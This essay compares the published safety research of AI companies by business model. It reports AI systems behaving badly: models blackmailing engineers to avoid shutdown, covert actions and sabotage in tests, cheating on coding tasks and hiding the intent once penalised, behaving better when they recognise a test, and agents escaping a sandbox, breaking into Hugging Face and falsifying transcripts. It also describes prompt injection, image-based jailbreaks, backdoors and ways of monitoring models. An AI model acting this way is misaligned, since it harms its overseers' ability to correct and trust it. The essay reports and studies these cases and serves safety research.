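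The evidence for differences between companies is weaker than the evidence for the trend. The 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and Finke points out that adding a paper to an index is a much smaller step than putting a post on a company's main blog.

In the replies to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a reader pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. Since the missing posts are nearly all about safety, adding them would raise Anthropic's safety share, and could flatten the decline if most of them are recent.

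Another reader objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models. This lowers the safety share of its publications without showing that it neglects the safety of those models. The same reader argued that companies publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can tell from public data how much of their effort goes into safety. Finke thought that successful results would at least appear after about six months, but the reader replied that they rarely do.

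That objection seems right, and it matters especially when comparing business models. If a frontier-model firm stops publishing its capability research, safety becomes a larger share of its publications, even if the firm does no more safety work than before. At a conglomerate, papers from a large science programme make safety's share smaller. A link between business model and safety share could therefore come entirely from what companies publish on other subjects.

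Counting papers avoids this problem but rewards size, and citations mostly reward older and more famous work. The choice has a large effect on the ranking:

| Measure | Leading companies, in order |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, publications from 2023 to May 2026 | Anthropic 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9, Alibaba 4 |
| The same list, 2023 and 2024 only | Google DeepMind 24, Anthropic 18, OpenAI 14, Meta 5, Alibaba 1 |
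| ETO, articles from 2019 to 2024, for companies in the four classes | Google 363, Microsoft 326, Amazon 194, Alibaba 125, Meta 124 |
| ETO, citations per article, for the same companies | Google 199.5, Microsoft 99.7, Alibaba 77.9, Meta 70.5, Amazon 59.0 |
| Strauss and colleagues, total citations of safety papers from 2020 to March 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, then Google DeepMind |

Google does well on every measure, but the cloud-centric firms' position depends almost entirely on the definition of safety research. In ETO's count, Amazon has at least two and a half times as many safety articles as either OpenAI or Anthropic, and Microsoft has more than four times as many. ETO's totals combine work on alignment, bias, explainability and reliability, so they can't show whether Microsoft and Amazon publish the kinds of research that their business model predicts.

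## What do companies that live by selling their own models publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI both make most of their money by selling access to their own most capable models, so if business models matter much, the two should publish similar safety research. The prediction was that both would publish alignment research, evaluations of dangerous abilities and reports of misuse. It left out interpretability, where the two companies differ most.

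### Alignment

In 2025, Anthropic reported that in fictional scenarios, models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The result suggested a gap in Claude's safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to close it.

They think this happened because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the test gave the model tools and let it act on its own. With little relevant training, the model seems to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

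The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI resists temptation. This helped surprisingly little until they changed the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime). Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

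| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting temptation | 15% |
| A similar amount, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising users about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the AI only gives advice to a user who faces the dilemma, whereas in the test the AI faces it. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour, while training on scenarios like the test mostly improved scores on the test. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution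 (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A competitor could use much of this. Kutasov and colleagues describe the six steps they used to make the advice data and identify the one that mattered most, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Frontier-model firms can be expected to be more reluctant to publish a training recipe than a description of a fault, but Anthropic published a good part of one. It had already used the methods in its own products, and most of the experiments used older models, so rivals may have gained less than they would have a year earlier.

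The method doesn't work in every case. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI's closest counterpart is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), written with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short set of rules against secretive behaviour before acting. They then tested both on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. O3's rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

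The trained models also got better at recognising when they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models don't think they are being tested. In both studies, a company teaches its model principles as well as correct behaviour, checks the result in unfamiliar situations and publishes reasons to doubt its own success.

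### Misuse

The two companies' misuse research is even more similar. In February 2024, OpenAI began publishing threat reports, which describe how people have tried to misuse its models. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts, according to OpenAI (2025). Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

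These reports depend on the companies' logs, which a developer would not have if people ran its model on their own computers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts, to produce code that would log in to several social media platforms automatically, and to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they thought about their own security.

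One company's logs still show only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. Companies therefore rely on one another for leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI started looking for the group after a tip from WhatsApp.

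Anthropic has also studied misuse by examining 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they orchestrate the work, and no longer for their technical skill. Anthropic used the findings to improve the filters built into Claude.

All this fits the prediction for frontier-model firms well. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to publish. In its September 2026 report, it accuses several Chinese developers of copying its models, and it names Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Copying can spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards, but it also costs Anthropic sales, so a company that sells its own model can protect its product by reporting misuse.

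Some of what Anthropic publishes about misuse is much less flattering. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were unusually easy to misuse in some settings where they operate a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. A company guided only by its reputation would presumably not have disclosed these faults in its product. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi reacted similarly to the company's 186-page report of August 2026, which contained alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, though the company also withheld some evidence.

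### Evaluation

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies dangerous AI abilities, concentrating on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Anthropic's research pages list 38 posts by this team, compared with 50 on alignment and 35 on interpretability. The team's evaluation of the Mythos model's hacking ability was partly a warning and partly an advertisement. Its choice of subjects can also serve the company. A recent study on the team's page concerns the spread of advanced hacking abilities and GLM-5.3, a model from the open-weights firm Z.ai. A company that sells closed models has an obvious interest in publicising the dangers of a free one, although the dangers may be real.

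Anthropic also gives away evaluation tools. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists Bloom, an open-source program that automatically tests a model's behaviour, and Petri, which audits models for misbehaviour. A January 2026 update to Petri added 70 scenarios, new comparisons between models and measures to stop models from detecting that they are being tested. Tools for testing any vendor's model look more like something a cloud-centric firm would publish, but a frontier-model firm may still gain from them if its tests become the standard.

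The Future of Life Institute gave both companies a C+ for risk assessment but put OpenAI slightly ahead, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. OpenAI's most distinctive research, however, is on chain of thought, the written reasoning that many recent models produce while they work towards an answer.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. The researchers then penalised the model for thoughts about cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat. OpenAI followed this in December 2025 with *Monitoring Monitorability*, which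 introduced 13 evaluations of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from customers, citing competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI can study reasoning text that its competitors never see, and publish its findings without releasing the text.

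OpenAI also uses the method itself. The Future of Life Institute describes a system in which one of OpenAI's strongest models reads the full reasoning and actions of the company's standard internal coding agents and alerts staff to anything suspicious. But the system wasn't monitoring the AI agents that escaped from their sealed-off computers during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said its monitor would have caught the early signs more than a day before the break-in.

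Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the incident, notes that the outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR, an independent evaluator, assessed. Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one mentions interpretability. This isn't strong evidence that OpenAI neglects the subject, because METR couldn't run the model after the incident, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. The tools for examining such an episode are also immature, as Henry acknowledges.

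### Interpretability, the hard case

Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the 17 interpretability papers from the three companies they studied, but their final table lists 19. The 17 may be left over from the version they published before fixing their code. Depending on who wrote the other two papers, Anthropic's share was between 63% and 74%. Either way, it published more interpretability papers than OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined.

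Delaney and colleagues suggest two explanations, hiring and the company's own values and history. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Olah did this work at Google and then at OpenAI. When he, Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, they made interpretability central to the new company. By 2021 they were working on the mathematics of language models' inner workings, about two years before Claude went on sale. Olah's research therefore began at a conglomerate and moved with him, which is hard to explain by what any of his employers sold.

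The same essay also contains the best evidence for the commercial reading. Some customers can't use AI that nobody can explain. Amodei's example is mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation. He writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations. He then tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest in interpretability themselves. He is at least partly trying to provoke them into doing so, since he argues that everyone should do more of this research.

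If Anthropic mainly wanted an advantage, it would be odd to give so much of the work away. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's most useful recent methods. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model learns to describe those numbers in words, and another learns to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers reward the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to include useful information in its description. The training doesn't require the description to be true, so the researchers check important findings by other means.

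Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the training code and finished versions for several popular open models, and rivals can use all of it. The release makes more sense as a way to attract researchers and spread the method than as a way to keep customers.

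Hiring doesn't fully explain the gap either, because OpenAI recruits from much the same pool of people and should have a similar incentive. But once Anthropic had a reputation for interpretability, specialists had more reason to go there, and OpenAI may have gained less from building a large team of its own. A small early difference could therefore grow even though both companies were responding sensibly to the same market.

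OpenAI has published some interpretability research. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined why a model trained to give bad answers on a narrow subject can start to misbehave more generally. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters, and could strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour by adjusting that pattern. In November 2025, OpenAI also published a method for training small models with most of their connections removed, which makes their workings easier to trace. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI more recently held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. If interpretability has become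 valuable enough to buy, the commercial case for it is probably stronger than in 2021.

Anthropic's programme has also become more practical. The team used to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks, but on December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete understanding has proved difficult, while translating the networks' internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on its models in production, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Amodei had set the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027.

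One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic wants to know why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both reasons could push OpenAI towards interpretability too, since the method it favours, monitoring written reasoning, is getting weaker.

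The difficulty of the original goal is a simpler explanation for the change than commercial pressure on a company preparing to list its shares. It could also explain why Google DeepMind's team, which belongs to a conglomerate, announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. History seems to better explain why Anthropic started so early and published so much, and usefulness seems to better explain what its team does now.

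### Do their customers explain the difference?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the same kind of product to largely different customers. In late 2024, OpenAI's finance chief said that consumer subscriptions supplied about three-quarters of its revenue. In 2025, Anthropic said that businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue. Because both companies have grown so fast, these figures are only a rough guide to the present.

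If business models predict safety research, a company that depends on consumers would publish more about scams, propaganda and emotional harm, and one that depends on businesses would publish more about reliable agents and explainable decisions. OpenAI's report on romance scams fits this prediction, but Anthropic's threat reports also cover fraud and propaganda. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on how ChatGPT affects users' emotional wellbeing, which also fits. Three months later, however, Anthropic published a study of people who turn to Claude for emotional support.

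Interpretability is a better fit for a company that sells to businesses, but Anthropic chose it before it had any customers. OpenAI's focus on written reasoning probably comes more from being the first to sell a reasoning model than from who bought it. Customers may affect which cases each company writes up, but they don't explain the largest difference in the companies' research.

Even the similarities may not come from the business model, because people who move between companies take their interests with them. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, helped lead OpenAI's alignment research until 2024.

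The business model is also an uneven guide to how much each company publishes. The Future of Life Institute lists 46 publications for Anthropic and 28 for OpenAI, so predicting either company's count from the other's gives an error of 18. For Anthropic, this is much better than using the average of the other eight companies, which is about 10 and gives an error of 36. For OpenAI, it is slightly worse, since the average of the others is about 12 and gives an error of 16. Across the two companies, the business model reduces the average error by 30%, but only because of the large improvement for Anthropic. The business model is a better guide to their research subjects, except that Anthropic's record would lead us to expect far more interpretability research than OpenAI has published.

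## What do cloud companies publish?

Microsoft and Amazon were predicted to publish mostly security, privacy and guardrail tools that work on any vendor's model, and much less about the alignment or inner workings of their own models.

The data for checking this are poor. The Future of Life Institute's table leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, and ETO's totals mix all topics. Strauss and colleagues cover Microsoft but not Amazon. They find that Microsoft's generative AI papers average 32 citations each, the fewest of the five companies they study, but they show the topics of its safety papers only in charts, which don't give numbers for topics with fewer than ten papers. Amazon and IBM submitted reports to Stanford CRFM's transparency index (2025), but Microsoft isn't among the 13 companies it covers.

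The remaining evidence is individual publications, which anyone can select to suit an argument, so the ones that don't fit the prediction deserve as much attention as the ones that do.

### Attacking 100 products

Since 2018, Microsoft has had a team that attacks the company's own AI systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations by October 2024.

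For each product, the team first identifies the damage that could result, then works out how someone could cause it. If an assistant summarises a user's email, for example, a scammer could send a message with hidden text telling the assistant to display a malicious link. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works because language models often fail to separate their user's instructions from text they are only supposed to process. The team also poses as users who mean no harm, such as a distressed person looking for advice, because a product can fail them too.

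The main lesson is that crude attacks work. Many academic papers study attacks that calculate exactly how to change an input to get a forbidden output, which usually requires full access to the model. The team often did as well or better with simple tricks. One model usually refused typed dangerous requests but often complied when the team wrote the instructions across an image. In another operation, the team found a weakness that testing the model alone would have missed. The service used outdated video software that could have let an attacker reach its internal resources.

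Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to "solve" AI safety. They aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, through repeated rounds of testing and repair. People in computer security generally take this approach, which differs considerably from Anthropic's attempts to give a model good values.

The findings come from Microsoft's own products, but the method would work on any company's. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the model or the product in any of their five case studies. Microsoft can therefore publish what it learned without embarrassing one of its products or a supplier.

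### Tools for anyone's model

The team automates much of its work with PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates attacks, sends them to a model and scores the answers. *PyRIT* (2024) describes the toolkit as "model- and platform-agnostic", which fits the prediction almost exactly. The toolkit can also use one model to attack another automatically, so an attacker could use it.

Microsoft has released several other tools and methods. The table shows the product each one supports, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Foundry is the platform where Microsoft's customers build AI products, using models from Microsoft or others.

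| Work | Models it can be used with | Related product |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, for automated attacks | Any | Foundry's AI Red Teaming Agent |
| ASSERT, which turns written rules into tests of a model or agent | Any | Foundry Control Plane |
| Agent Control Specification, a common format for rules on what an agent may do | Any | Foundry, which can log how agents' rules are enforced |
| Spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection | Any, since it changes only the input | Foundry |
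| TaskTracker, which detects prompt injection | Models whose internal activity the user can read | None named |
| Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner for hidden backdoors | Models whose weights the user has | None named |

Spotlighting marks text from outside sources, for example by putting a special character between the words, so that the model can recognise it as material to read, not instructions to follow. In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft reported that the method cut the success rate of attacks hidden in such text from over 50% to below 2% in their experiments. They tested it on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sells to its customers.

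Microsoft also ran a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to trick a simulated AI email program. It compiled their more than 200,000 attempts into a free dataset. More recently, its researchers described "AI recommendation poisoning", in which a website hides instructions behind a "summarize with AI" button so that the reader's assistant will favour certain products in future. Neither piece of work is specific to Microsoft's models.

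A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and activated by a particular trigger. Microsoft's researchers found that part of the trigger can be enough to activate it, such as "dep" when the full word is "deploy". Their scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to corrupt them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of those examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effects on the model's output and internal attention. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. The scanner recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code.

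*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers built a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then tried the scanner's first step, sampling text from the model without a prompt. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The scanner may still do well on the simpler backdoors it was mainly designed for, since a style of talking is harder to find than a fixed phrase and the researchers tested only the sampling step.

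TaskTracker and the scanner both look at what happens inside models, including those made by other companies. The prediction that cloud-centric firms would have little reason to do this was too simple, because a company that hosts many models from outside developers has a strong reason to look inside them for sabotage.

### When Microsoft builds the model

Microsoft also trains its own large models. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) presented a reasoning model trained without using other developers' models as teachers. The team used a single reward to penalize both helping with unsafe requests and refusing harmless ones, weighting each error by how much harm could result. The model learned safety in the same training process as mathematics and programming. Microsoft AI's technical report (2026) describes building internal safety benchmarks and attacking the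 model throughout its development.

This is alignment research on the company's own model, and it uses an internal benchmark that outsiders can't run on their models. The documentation is also uneven. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has a heading for an acceptable-use policy but no policy under it, and it refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations.

Microsoft gives more detail about its image generators. It tested MAI-Image-1 without filters, added filters for requests and images, then tested it again on its own hostile prompts and a public benchmark. Testers noticed that the model might add children nobody had asked for to a scene, such as a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filters stricter, accepting that they would block some harmless images. For the next version, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand and found very few potentially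 harmful ones.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers more extreme risks. It commits the company to modelling how each high-risk ability could cause harm and using the results to guide its tests. The 2026 update explains how Microsoft tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the framework is a policy and contains few research findings.

The Future of Life Institute's count excludes model cards, so it would probably miss much of what Microsoft has published about the safety of its own models. There are few of these publications so far, so they weaken the prediction only a little. When the reasoning model became available for public testing in August, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) still promoted the cloud business by advertising Foundry's built-in evaluation and safety features as part of the offer.

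### Research with no obvious product

Microsoft's transparency report may make the link between the company's research and its products look closer than it is. Microsoft wrote the report largely to reassure customers, so it had good reason to feature research they can buy or download. Microsoft Research is a large organisation that publishes on many subjects, and some of its work is hard to explain by what the company sells.

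The best counterexample to the idea that cloud companies choose research to support their sales is a 2018 fairness study. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's own program was wrong for about 21% of darker-skinned women and IBM's for about 35%, while both were almost always right about lighter-skinned men.

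More recently, Microsoft's researchers found that people who use AI for a task at work report doing less critical thinking. The finding is awkward for a company that sells AI assistants to offices, though it rests on people's own impressions. Microsoft has since used it to design tools that support thinking, so it may eventually lead to a product.

Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center studies whether safety tests measure what they are supposed to. It found serious problems in common measures of how easily a model can be attacked, and in using one model to grade another. This looks like basic research, and it casts doubt on methods that Microsoft uses. But the center's work became the basis for ASSERT, which Microsoft has built into Foundry.

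Microsoft Research has published alignment methods too. In 2024, Corby Rosset and colleagues described a way to train a model on comparisons between answers without first reducing each answer to a single score. They tested it on a small Microsoft model and did not link it to a product. Like much work on human feedback, it could equally be classed as research on making models more capable.

Neither a few examples nor a list of Foundry features can show whether most of Microsoft's safety research has a commercial purpose. To find out, someone would have to sort Microsoft's articles in ETO's count by topic and by the models they apply to. For now, the prediction fits Microsoft's security research well but may fit the rest poorly.

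### Amazon tests its own models

Amazon's record is more mixed. Two of its most detailed safety reports apply only to Nova, its own family of models. They follow its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which Amazon published for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework sets a threshold for each of three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must add extra safeguards or pause deployment. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could reliably enable a non-expert to make and use such a weapon, beyond what public sources already allow.

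Amazon reports its results more frankly than one might expect from a company with a product to sell. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, asked the model 120 questions about biology. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts thought it definitely should not answer. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross the biological threshold, and Amazon judged the model safe to release.

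*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the next test, which was much larger. Nemesys recruited nearly 800 people to examine whether Nova 2.0 Lite would help someone plan an attack. The model stayed below the overall threshold, but it improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring. The report doesn't give the size of the improvement, so readers can't judge how close the model came to the threshold.

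Evaluations of dangerous abilities are what one would expect a frontier-model firm to publish. They don't strictly contradict the prediction for cloud-centric firms, which was about research on alignment and models' inner workings, but they don't support it either. Amazon attributes its evaluations to the commitments it made at the Paris summit. Companies with quite different business models made similar commitments, so the commitments may explain these reports better than the cloud business does. Krishna and colleagues also note that the Nova 2.0 Lite results are a guide to the safety of a product, Amazon's agent-building service Nova Act, which runs on a version of the same model.

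The guardrail products are a much better match. Amazon rents models to customers through its Bedrock service, where it also sells Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for harmful content, private information and prompt injection. Since 2024, customers have also been able to use the filters on models they run elsewhere. One feature translates a company's rules into formal logic and checks whether a model's answer is consistent with them. But Guardrails is a paid service rather than a publication, so if Amazon puts its general-purpose safety work into products and its work on Nova into reports, anyone who looks only at the reports will misjudge its priorities.

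Amazon also pays for research that others publish. In the first round of its Nova AI Challenge, which ended in 2025, five university teams built safer coding assistants and five others tried to make them produce dangerous code. Amazon supplied the defending teams with a coding model built for the contest. Amazon sells coding assistants, so the subject is close to its business, but others can also use the results. The winning defenders, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, released a training method and applied it to open models. ETO would not credit Amazon for a paper of this kind unless one of the authors worked there. The same rule would apply to Microsoft for papers from the 18 university laboratories to which it gives unrestricted funding for safety and security research.

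### A smaller company with similar habits

IBM is a useful comparison because it also sells to businesses but earns most of its revenue from software and consulting. It has more safety articles than Amazon in ETO's count.

IBM's best-known tools fit the cloud prediction closely. In 2018, IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for attacking and defending models, and AI Fairness 360, for measuring and reducing bias. Both are free and work on models from many sources. IBM's Granite Guardian models, which anyone can download, screen the inputs and outputs of other developers' models as well as IBM's own. IBM also sells watsonx.governance, which customers can use to monitor models running on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

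So a company can publish like a cloud-centric firm without being one. Like Microsoft and Amazon, IBM has many business customers who use models from several suppliers, and this may matter more than renting out computers. Anthropic also sells to businesses but publishes far more about the inner workings of its own model, so selling to businesses isn't enough by itself to explain this pattern. The difference may be that Anthropic needs its customers to choose Claude, while IBM can earn money whichever model they choose.

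## What do conglomerates publish?

Google DeepMind and xAI both belong to groups whose other businesses mostly fund them. The prediction was that such laboratories would publish on a broad range of safety topics until models became central to the group's revenue. The Future of Life Institute lists 40 safety publications for Google DeepMind and none for xAI, so the prediction is wrong about at least one of them.

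### Google DeepMind's plan

The fullest account of Google DeepMind's safety research comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It has 30 authors, including Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. They divide the ways AI could cause severe harm into four areas:

| Area | Example or definition | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A hacker gets an AI's help to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
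| Misalignment | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | An AI running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them wouldn't prevent it | No |

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent most of the severe ones. They leave out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. Omitting them is also convenient for Google, since some structural risks come from competition between companies like it. But the reason is plausible, and they do warn that competitive pressure could start a race to the bottom on safety.

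The plan for misalignment has two parts. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge answers that are too hard to check alone. The second is to limit the model's access and monitor what it does in case the training has failed, as one would with an employee who could be a spy. The paper cautions against training the model on the monitor's verdicts, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour. OpenAI's researchers had recently seen this happen with a model that cheated on programming tasks.

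Shah and colleagues think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training. Competitors could use these methods too. Shah and colleagues also say they hope to build agreement on safety standards, which is an ordinary reason for a company to publish.

### Evaluations and watermarks

Google DeepMind tests models for dangerous abilities to decide whether they need extra protection against misuse. It sets a threshold for an ability such as hacking and chooses tests that should show whether a model is close to it. If the model does badly enough, the company can argue that the model could not cause the harm. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards and has a team attack them. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the fact that real criminals might try much harder.

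In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of the first Gemini models for persuasion, hacking, self-replication and reasoning about themselves. They found some early warning signs, but no strong dangerous abilities. In 2025, they added 16 tests of whether models understand their own situation and can evade oversight, and found neither ability at a worrying level.

Another set of tests depended on data from elsewhere in Google. Google's threat intelligence staff had collected more than 12,000 cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, which Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues used to help design 50 hacking challenges. An independent laboratory would struggle to get such data. Belonging to a conglomerate can therefore affect what safety research is possible, as well as who pays for it.

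The company's watermarking research also suits the whole group. SynthID puts a hidden signal into text, images, audio and video made by Google's models. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. SynthID's text version uses a secret key to give these choices scores that look random, then favours the higher ones. Readers shouldn't notice, but a program with the key can detect that the words score higher than they would by chance.

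In 2024, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues reported a trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users rated watermarked and ordinary text about equally. The watermark works less well on short factual answers, which leave little choice of words, and heavy rewriting or translation can weaken it. Google released the code for the text watermark, so other developers can use it.

Watermarking at Google is a good example of safety research that several of a conglomerate's businesses can use. Google's search engine and YouTube both become less useful if nobody can tell what is real, and its cloud customers were the first to get SynthID, its watermark, for images in 2023. The Future of Life Institute counts strong watermarking among the company's achievements.

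### Giving up on complete understanding

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of small models whose weights Google gives away. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will match an idea people recognise, such as a city or a lie. Training so many autoencoders is expensive, so the release let outsiders do research they couldn't otherwise afford. It revealed little about Gemini, the model Google sells.

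The team was already losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. Early in 2025, János Kramár and others on the team reported poor results on practical tasks and said they would give the method less priority. In a July interview with Rob Wiblin, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. The team announced its change of strategy in December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

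The main reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 making them reproduce a model's internal activity more accurately, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. The researchers learned more once they tried to use the method. It was good at finding things they hadn't thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when they already knew what they wanted to detect or change.

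The second reason was that models had become more interesting. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misalignment, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. This crude method worked better than sparse autoencoders, and researchers needed only a very partial understanding of the model to use it.

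The team now measures its progress on tasks that stand in for real safety problems, and tries the easiest methods first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether the work is producing results.

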